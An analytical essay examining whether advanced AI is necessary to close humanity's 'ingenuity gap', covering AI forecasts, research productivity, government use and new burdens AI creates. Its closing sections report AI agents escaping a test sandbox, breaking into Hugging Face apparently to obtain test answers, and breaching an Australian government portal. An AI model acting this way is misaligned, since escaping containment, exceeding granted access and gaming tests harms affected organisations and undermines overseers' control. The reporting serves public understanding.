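In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus quotes Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying that he expects the world to miss its climate goals anyway and would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it because of the energy it uses. Schmidt did not claim that nothing else could work. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Hassabis and Musk also have large stakes, which is a good reason to check their arguments but does not refute them.

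The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023) that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". That claim is about lost benefits and would be equally true of slowing any useful medical research. In January 2026, he came closer to arguing that AI is necessary. In a transcript from The a16z Show, he says that without AI people would now be panicking about depopulation and the economy, and Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen* describes AI as arriving at the perfect moment. The world's population will probably keep growing for decades, so a panic would be premature, though the workforce is already shrinking in countries such as Japan.

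The most detailed hopes come from the head of the AI company Anthropic. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This is a claim about speed. He thinks human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century, since death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. (At that pace they would be 78 percent lower after 75 years.)

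In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because the method for building it is simple and someone else would use it. This implies that people will build advanced AI whether or not they need it, but doesn't show that they need it.

### The argument in four premises

None of these men sets out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together:

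1. Some grave problems are growing and will do great harm within decades.
2. People cannot expand their own brainpower, or learn to cooperate, fast enough to solve them.
3. Companies can copy AI workers and run millions of them, so AI can supply the missing ideas in time.
4. Better technology can make cooperation unnecessary where it has failed, as cheap clean energy would do the work of a climate treaty.

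Climate change fits the first premise well, but it has no single deadline. The UN's climate panel estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten years of delay at that rate adds just under 0.2°C. A late solution would still prevent some harm, and so would a partial one now, even if the world misses its official goals, as Schmidt expects.

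The second premise is too strong as Hassabis put it. In 2015, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century if governments did only what they had pledged for the Paris Agreement. Ten years later, it expected 2.8°C from the policies already in force. Collective action has done something meaningful, though not enough to keep warming well below 2°C, the agreement's goal. Cheaper solar power and batteries helped, which supports Hassabis's faith in technology, but engineers developed both without advanced AI.

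### Marginal returns to intelligence

The third premise starts from a real difference between AI and people. A company that has trained a powerful model can use the same computers to run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he doesn't think it would solve everything at once. He suggests asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more gets done when only intelligence increases. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. More intelligence likewise achieves little when something else is holding up the work, and Amodei lists five things that can do so.

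| Limit | Example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments can take months | Invent laboratory methods that replace some of them |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the data to choose between theories | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems defy long-range prediction | Very little |
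| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments slow useful inventions | Improve the system of clinical trials, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | A chip has room for only so many reliable transistors | Nothing |

The effect of such limits is easy to calculate. If a project needs *T* years of thinking and *W* years of waiting, and AI thinks *s* times as fast as people, the project takes

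*T/s + W*

years. Suppose a new battery takes ten years, six for design and analysis and four for ageing tests and building a factory. AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the total to just over four years. AI that thinks a million times as fast saves only another three weeks.

Amodei has two answers. Copies of an AI can work on many projects at once, so the same four years could produce many new batteries instead of one. Better ideas can also shorten the wait. He says clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients.

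He bases his forecast for biology on how past discoveries happened. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new method such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He notes that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. However, they spent much of that time on experiments to find out what CRISPR did, so cleverness alone would not have saved all 25 years. Some scientists may also make several major discoveries because their earlier success got them the best laboratories.

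Amodei is much less confident about poverty, peace and government, where human constraints matter most. This is a problem for the claim that only advanced AI can close the gap. Hassabis and Schmidt argue for turning to AI because cooperation has failed, so their case depends on technology making cooperation unnecessary.

### Can abundance replace agreement?

Solar power has already reduced the need for countries to agree on cutting emissions. Each country gets only a small share of the benefit from cutting its own emissions, but once clean power is cheaper than coal, a country gains by switching even if no other country does.

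Amodei expects AI-assisted research to make many objections to climate action moot in this way. Hassabis goes further and imagines that fusion, better batteries and superconductors could make energy almost free, so that countries short of water could desalinate seawater.

The mechanism is sound and is the best part of the argument, but it doesn't work everywhere. New clean power has to be cheaper than existing coal plants, which their owners have already paid for, as well as new ones. Removing carbon dioxide from the air, which Amodei also hopes AI will improve, produces little that anyone wants to buy, so governments would still have to agree on who pays. Abundant energy can also make a shared problem worse. Several Indian states give farmers free or very cheap electricity, and many farmers have used it to pump groundwater faster than the rain replaces it.

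### Three strengths of the claim

Even if all four premises were true, they would not show what kind of AI the world needs. The claim that only advanced, general AI can solve certain problems is much stronger than the claim that those problems need some kind of AI, or that AI helps.

Biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over 30 to 40 years, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from these and then predicted about 200 million in a year. At the biologists' average pace, that would have taken at least 40,000 years. Predictions are less reliable than measurements, but it is hard to see how people could have covered nearly all known proteins without AI.

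But AlphaFold is built for a narrow task. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), reports that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a general model from 2023. AlphaFold's success is strong evidence that AI helps and good evidence that some problems need AI. It is no evidence that they need advanced AI, and if anything it suggests that they don't. Amodei acknowledges that AlphaFold is a narrow tool in a narrow domain, yet he cites it as proof of principle for a general AI that could do nearly everything biologists do.

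People also confuse hopes for advanced AI with a need for it. In December 2025, Hassabis described his best case in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* as "radical abundance", in which people have solved society's biggest problems. Perhaps advanced AI could do that, but that wouldn't mean only advanced AI could.

To establish the strongest claim, someone would have to name a problem, show that it will do grave harm by a certain date, and show that people would solve it in time with advanced AI but not with narrow AI. None of the five men's statements does this.

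### Aguirre's alternative

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, thinks people can get almost everything they want from AI without building the most dangerous kind, which combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would let companies build what he calls Tool AI, systems that are weak in at least one of these properties or that people can reliably control. Examples of the weaker systems are a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant system that only answers questions, which is general but passive. People could also combine several such components into a larger system that they can monitor. To discourage companies from building systems with all three properties, he would make them strictly liable for any harm those systems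 cause. He would also cap the computation that any system may use.

He accepts that curing every disease would take longer this way, and he considers that a real loss. But he thinks it is safer to err by waiting, because people can still build advanced AI once researchers know how to make it safe, while a catastrophe could be permanent. He expects almost everyone to benefit eventually. That is too optimistic if the wait lasts for decades, since many people would die during it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to weigh those deaths in a model of when to launch advanced AI.

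Defenders of general AI can reply that narrow systems cannot handle the hardest problems. Hassabis looks for three features when he chooses problems for today's AI: a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear score to maximise. Protein folding has all three, but planning a country's energy system has no single score, and nobody has data on how people will respond to technology that doesn't exist yet. Somebody also has to choose which questions to work on, and Hassabis considers this the hardest part of science. He expects the biggest advances to come from connecting distant fields, which would be difficult for a system trained on only one.

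That is a good argument for generality but a weaker one for autonomy, and Aguirre would allow a capable general system that acts only when people direct it. Hassabis expects something similar for the next decade or so, with human experts supplying the hypotheses and AI tools making those experts perhaps 10 or even 100 times as efficient. A tenfold gain across all research would offset about 43 years of falling American research productivity at the past rate.

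Autonomy mainly adds speed. If a million AI workers each made one important decision a day, and a human reviewer could check 50 a day, a company would need 20,000 reviewers to keep up. How much the delay from human review matters depends on what else is slow. In mathematics, nearly all the work is thinking, so waiting for people could slow AI a great deal, though leaving a theorem unproved for longer does little harm. A power grid takes years to build whoever designs it, so a few weeks of human review would hardly change the completion date.

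The harder part of Aguirre's proposal is keeping AI at that level. He concedes that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. He also cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If other kinds of AI improved as quickly, a fixed cap on computation would within five years allow systems that once needed about 100 times as much.

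Governments would therefore have to keep tightening the limit together, but the necessity argument assumes they can't cooperate like that. Aguirre answers that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments would have few firms to supervise. Having few producers also made it easier to protect the ozone layer, though none of them expected to earn trillions of dollars from the product. If governments cannot maintain the limit, people may end up with advanced AI even where Tool AI would have been enough.

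## Whether AI supplies the kind of ingenuity that is short

The argument for relying on AI, whether advanced or narrow, assumes that AI produces the kind of ideas that are missing. Homer-Dixon's theory can help test this assumption because it separates technical ideas from social ones, and finding a solution from putting it into practice. So far AI has been best by far at finding technical solutions. It has done much less to speed up putting solutions into practice, and there is little evidence that it gets people to accept reforms they expect to lose from.

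The four limits on supply that Homer-Dixon listed have therefore loosened by very different amounts.

| Limit on supply | How far AI has loosened it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on science | A great deal, where people or computers can check the answer | Experiments and trials take time |
| Shortage of capital | Partly, because some expert work now costs far less | Clinics, power lines and staff still cost money |
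| Market failure | Slightly, by detecting damage that nobody used to measure | Governments still have to make polluters pay |
| Social friction | Hardly at all | Groups that would lose from a reform can still block it |

### Technical ideas

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had run it through several proof-checkers and that every step was valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*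 (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

AI is also very good at more routine research. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 research problems whose answers nobody had published. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, a commercial OpenAI model, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. Without web access, the model still solved 46.

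Astra's price matters for countries with few scientists. An expert who earns $150,000 a year and works 250 days costs $600 a day, about 200 times the price of the same calculation with Astra.

AI is easing the first of Homer-Dixon's constraints on science, the limits of human cognition. It now finds proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, and it does specialised calculations across more areas of physics than any one person could learn.

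However, he was thinking mainly of ecosystems and societies, and a proof can be correct without helping anyone understand it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This hardly matters for many practical purposes, since an engineer can use a formula without following its derivation. It matters more when nobody can check the answer quickly, as with a claim that an aquifer will stay fresh for thirty years, which no program can verify.

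AI has done well with at least one very complex natural system, the weather. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model had beaten the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of the measures tested. But weather forecasters have decades of detailed records and learn every day whether they were right, while nobody has records like that for a fishery near collapse.

Someone also has to choose the research questions. The physics problems were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. In their experience, AI agents that pick their own problems tend to dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to a related question when the first is too hard. As of October 2026, agents working on their own had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They were already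 excellent assistants to people who had decided what to calculate, and an agent used this way is close to the capable but directed system that Aguirre would allow.

### Delivery in software

Software is the best place to see what happens after AI produces an idea, because programmers record every stage of their work. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is added.

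In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their pull requests within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44, and they got larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. AI probably caused only part of the increase. A comparison of developers who had adopted AI with their coworkers in the same month put the gain at about 46 percent, and some of the paper's other methods gave smaller and less certain figures.

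Review then became the constraint. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced twice as many. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work and by the end covered 84 percent of changes. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, which suggests that AI can ease some limits on delivery as well as be held back by them. However, the number of reversals doesn't reflect faults that nobody noticed.

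AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. That is a bad sign for government agencies, many of which depend on computer systems several decades old.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that the gains from AI shrink at each step towards a finished product. The full set of AI tools raised the number of saved changes to code by 180 percent, the number of projects people worked on by 50 percent and the number of published releases by 30 percent. In four large app stores, new apps became more common, but people did not spend more total time with them, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. Demirer and colleagues can't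 yet tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find the good ones.

They explain the pattern by how badly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25, and a value that low means the two are close to being needed in fixed proportions. A simplified version of their model with equal weights is

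*output = (½ × code*<sup>−3</sup> *+ ½ × review*<sup>−3</sup>*)*<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *code* is what AI helps to write, *review* is all the later human work, and both start at 1. (The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.) If AI doubles the amount of code, output rises by 21 percent. If AI supplies unlimited code, output rises by only 26 percent. But if the firm doubles review as well as code, output doubles.

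This is the weakest-link account that Charles Jones gave of the whole economy, and Demirer and colleagues provide one of its first tests. Applied to an ingenuity gap, it implies that when technical ideas are already plentiful compared with the means of using them, more ideas add little and expanding those means adds a great deal. The estimates come from software and from tools available up to early 2026, and the constraint would loosen if AI could review and publish code as reliably as people.

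### Delivery in the physical world

Medicine has a slower version of the same problem. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a biological target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a drug called rentosertib. The company had a candidate drug by early 2021, about 18 months after it began searching for a target. In a trial of 71 patients, with results reported in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

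In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase III trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (Jinrongjie, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, the whole process would take roughly a decade, of which the AI-assisted design took about a year and a half. People with this disease typically live three to five years after diagnosis, so many of those who have it today will die before the drug is available, even if it works.

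Some of that delay is unavoidable, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse. In other cases, the delay comes mostly from people being slow to act. The UN Environment Programme runs a system that uses satellites and AI to spot large methane leaks, many of them at oil and gas sites, and alerts the governments and companies responsible. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas and also a fuel that companies can sell, so plugging a leak can pay for itself. In the system's first two years, the UN sent about 1,200 alerts and got a response to around 1 percent of them. By late 2025, the response rate had risen to 12 percent.

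Cheap detection does ease one of Homer-Dixon's limits a little. Market prices leave out damage to the air and the open sea partly because nobody measures it, and a government can't tax a leak it doesn't know about. In 2024 researchers working with Global Fishing Watch used AI to find ships in satellite images and estimated that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Governments could use this kind of detection to enforce fishing limits if they have agreed on them and are willing to send patrol boats.

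### AI in government offices

If the shortage lies in institutions, AI could help most by making them work better. Several governments have tried this with ordinary commercial software.

The largest British trial gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that users thought they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of how much time software saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

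The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own 1,000 Copilot licences, comparing how staff performed set tasks with and without the tool. Staff using Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster but worse, and they took longer over spreadsheet analysis and made more mistakes. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

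The Department for Work and Pensions improved on the first trial by comparing about 3,500 staff who had Copilot with colleagues who did not. Its evaluation, published in 2026, estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. That is a useful gain if it is real, but the estimate again relies on staff reports of their own time, and drafting letters faster does not change the rules officials apply.

A tool built for one task did better. In 2025 British officials used Consult, developed by the government's own AI team, to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. The job took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Reading that many responses by hand would have taken officials months. Ministers still had to settle policy questions such as who should pay for new pipes.

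San Francisco went further and used AI to look for rules it could do without. Its city attorney used a tool built at Stanford University to search the city's laws for every report that officials must write. The tool found roughly 500 such requirements, and in 2025 he proposed dropping or simplifying more than a third of them. Teles and Pahlka complain about this kind of clutter, which had lasted partly because nobody had time to read the whole code. Elected supervisors still had to vote on the changes, but useless reports have far fewer defenders than tax breaks or zoning rules.

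All of these gains came from language models already in ordinary use, so they do not support the view that governments must wait for something more advanced.

### Helping people agree

A harder test is whether AI can help people who disagree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

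More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, so the result does not show that AI beats a professional mediator. The result is still impressive for a system running on a 2022 language model.

A Kentucky county later tried something similar on a much larger scale. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area submitted about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. One popular idea was to bring in more medical specialists so that people would not have to travel to Nashville.

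These are good results for disputes in which people misunderstand one another or don't know how much they already agree. But many of the reforms in Olson's theory fail because their opponents understand perfectly well what they would lose. In the sugar example, a government could abolish the quota, compensate growers in full each year and still leave the country better off. People can find that bargain without AI, but it is hard to strike because growers doubt that future governments would keep paying, and no consumer has much reason to campaign for it.

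AI might help with the second obstacle by making it almost free to take part in politics. A consumer who stands to save $5 won't spend an evening writing to a legislator, but she might let an AI assistant do it for a few cents. But her opponents can use the same assistant. By 2025 a British company was selling homeowners AI-written objections to their neighbours' building plans for £45.

Research on AI as a negotiator is at an earlier stage. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which people from many countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents reached more deals, while domineering ones got more out of the deals they made, which is broadly consistent with research on human negotiators. One entrant did well by tricking rival agents into revealing their strategies. The competition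 shows that AI can bargain competently over a price or a contract, but no agent had to persuade voters to accept the result, which is usually the hardest part of an agreement between governments.

### Is AI learning the wrong things?

Homer-Dixon's more basic reason for doubt is that AI learns from the knowledge people already have, which he called "unbalanced" in an interview with the Canada School of Public Service (video published February 2026). People have written a great deal about how to make laptops but much less about effective ways to act together on problems such as climate change. An AI trained on that record should therefore be strong where people are already strong. He put this tentatively and allowed that AI might fix some of the problem.

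AI can go beyond what people have written, as the Riemann proof shows. Developers achieve this partly by letting a model attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This method works best when a computer can quickly tell success from failure, as it can by checking a proof or running a program. The results of a water treaty, however, take decades to appear, and historians may still disagree about them. Training AI this way could therefore make the imbalance worse, which would strengthen Homer-Dixon's case.

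AI can also learn about cooperation from how people cooperate. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. Some players started with much more than others. Each chose how much to put into a shared fund, which then grew, and a rule determined how it was paid out. The researchers trained an AI system on the behaviour of earlier players and had it search for the rule that would win the most votes. The rule it found rewarded people for the share of their own money they put in, so a poor player who gave nearly everything did well. Anyone who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. In later games, real players voted for this rule over the standard alternatives, including an equal split and a payout in proportion to the amount contributed.

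That is a small piece of social ingenuity, and a narrow system produced it without training on any political theory. But the conditions were very favorable. The game lasted ten rounds, everyone could see the results, and the richest players could not stop the vote.

The best reply to Homer-Dixon is that the written record contains more social knowledge than he allows. It covers Ostrom's fisheries, Auckland's zoning reform and the Montreal Protocol, and his definition of ingenuity includes ideas that aren't new. Language models have also learned a good deal about how people react. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, then a leading model, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects (a perfect match would be 1), and it did about as well on experiments that were still unpublished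 when its training ended. A government could use a model like that to test the wording of a reform before announcing it.

This reply weakens Homer-Dixon's reason but not his conclusion. A transport official in New York could have looked up how Istanbul builds subways years ago, without AI. AI is useful because it makes that knowledge easier to find and adapt to local conditions, but it doesn't give the official the authority to act on it.

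### Where the innovation goes

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues in *Mind the Gap* that AI is not meeting the needs that matter most to the public. In 2017 the Royal Society and the polling company Ipsos MORI asked British people what they wanted from AI. They hoped for help with health, education, security and social care, and had no interest in art made by AI. Lawrence writes that eight years later AI had made remarkable progress in imitating human creativity but had not met the needs people had named.

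Lawrence, who holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, attributes this to how companies fund research. A firm earns money from its research and puts some of it into more research. This cycle works well when customers will pay and the firm can measure what it earns, but badly for something like social care, where much of the benefit is hard to measure and the people most in need often can't pay. This is a market failure of the kind Homer-Dixon described, and better AI does not correct it, because a more capable model gives firms more to sell to their existing customers.

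Governments could step in, but Lawrence thinks they often fail because the people who commission technology don't understand the work it is meant to support. He cites the British Post Office, which relied on a faulty accounting system called Horizon and prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for money that had never gone missing. He also cites Lorenzo, a patient-records system that was part of a British health-service computing programme that cost more than £10 billion before the government abandoned it. AI makes the same mistake easy to repeat. In 2025 the American cost-cutting drive DOGE used an AI tool to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool read only the first part of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

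His remedy is to build systems with the people who will use them. He cites Data Science Africa, an organisation whose members have worked since 2015 on projects that run from the farmer's field to the ministry of agriculture. He also wants institutions to invest the time AI saves, for instance by letting nurses or teachers who have solved a problem use it to show others how. The plan is sensible, but it needs managers who protect those hours. The British Copilot trials provide no evidence that the 26 minutes saved each day turn into shared knowledge on their own.

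Lawrence also rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence. He compares it to an "artificial general vehicle" that would be the best way to travel both to another continent and to the end of the road. The comparison is less convincing now, since the model that solved 49 physics problems in many specialties can also write software and draft letters. His argument about public needs doesn't depend on this comparison, because a very general AI could still mostly serve whoever pays for it.

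Some recent projects address the needs he has in mind. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon was likely to arrive, up to four weeks ahead, which gave them time to decide what to plant and when. In Nigeria, the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary-school pupils practised English with a chatbot, with teachers' guidance. Pupils with access to the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test, enough to move an average pupil ahead of roughly 62 percent of the others. Both projects used existing AI, and a public body paid for the delivery in each case because no company had much to gain from it.

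Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an assistant built on an OpenAI model that warns clinicians when they seem to be making a mistake. Across nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025, clinicians who had the assistant made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment, though their patients did not report clearly better recoveries. At first many clinicians ignored the warnings. They started to respond reliably only after Penda appointed colleagues to coach them, tracked who acted on the warnings and recognized those who did.

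## Whether AI also raises the need for ingenuity

An ingenuity gap can widen because the supply of ingenuity falls or because the need for it rises. AI could help institutions solve more problems every year and still leave them further behind, if it also creates new problems or makes existing ones arrive sooner. Tainter's curve rests on a similar idea, that solutions bring lasting burdens of their own. Evidence that AI increases the supply of ingenuity therefore isn't enough to show that AI narrows the gap.

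### Two growth rates

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a society's supply of social ingenuity and its requirement for it both start at 100, so there is no gap. Without AI, supply grows by 1 percent a year and the requirement by 3 percent. AI makes both grow faster.

| Case | Growth of supply | Growth of requirement | Supply after ten years | Requirement after ten years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
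| No AI | 1% | 3% | 110 | 134 | 24 |
| AI helps institutions a little | 3% | 6% | 134 | 179 | 45 |
| AI helps institutions a lot | 7% | 6% | 197 | 179 | none |

When AI helps a little, supply reaches 134, which would have met the requirement in a world without AI. But the requirement has risen to 179, so the gap is nearly twice as large as before and has grown from 18 to 25 percent of what the society needs. If AI lifts social ingenuity by 7 percent a year, supply stays ahead even though the requirement grows just as fast.

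A society that is already behind would have to wait longer. If it went ten years without AI, and its supply of ingenuity then grew 7 percent a year while its need grew 6 percent, it would take about 21 more years to catch up.

Nobody can measure these growth rates, because Homer-Dixon's theory has no unit of ingenuity. But some events in 2026 show how AI can give institutions more to do.

### The attack on HAWK

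Digital signatures prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. Future quantum computers could forge most of the signatures in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a public contest to find replacements. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the schemes that got through 18 months of evaluation.

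In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, which exists as a target for code-breakers, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

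HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, having known about the attack since Anthropic showed it to them in June. According to The Hacker News (2026), they concluded that the obvious repairs, such as doubling HAWK's parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the requirement for ingenuity. NIST lost a candidate it had spent a long time evaluating, but the problem would have been much bigger if the weakness had surfaced after companies adopted HAWK. AI may also have brought the discovery forward only slightly. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later that week (though it is easier to find an attack once you know one exists). NIST also had eight other candidates, which is the kind of slack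 Homer-Dixon recommends.

Anthropic's second result was harder to check than the HAWK attack, where anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. The model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography, as it already has in software, where AI finds bugs faster than people can confirm and repair them.

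### Break-ins by AI agents

Also in July 2026, some experimental models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI. His complaint, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

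The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The state also claims that the company refused to give detailed information about all of them (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

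An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's Medicare health scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. By then about 92 days had passed since the breach, 83 of them before OpenAI sent the email.

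The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then examined the government's own role. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that official procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

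Both cases seem to have done little direct harm, but because of them officials now have to decide when a company must report such an incident, who is liable when nobody ordered the break-in, and which agency takes charge. Australia had an agreed plan less than five months after the breach, which is fast for a government, but the law itself is not due until 2027.

### Floods of paperwork

AI has also made it much easier to write to an institution, but reading what people send can still take as long as before. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, received just over 30,000 applications in 2022–23 and about 44,000 two years later. Its president, Adam Hatcher, has linked the rise to people preparing claims with AI, though new workplace laws also added to the caseload.

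The US National Institutes of Health found that one scientist had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. In 2025 it limited each lead researcher to six a year, partly because of AI-written proposals. AI tools also create work for courts because they sometimes make up precedents. By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with made-up precedents. These cases are a tiny share of all litigation, but in each one a judge or an opposing lawyer has to search for a ruling that does not exist.

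Institutions were vulnerable to floods of paperwork before anyone used language models to write it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A clerk can group identical form letters, but AI can make that harder by wording every letter differently.

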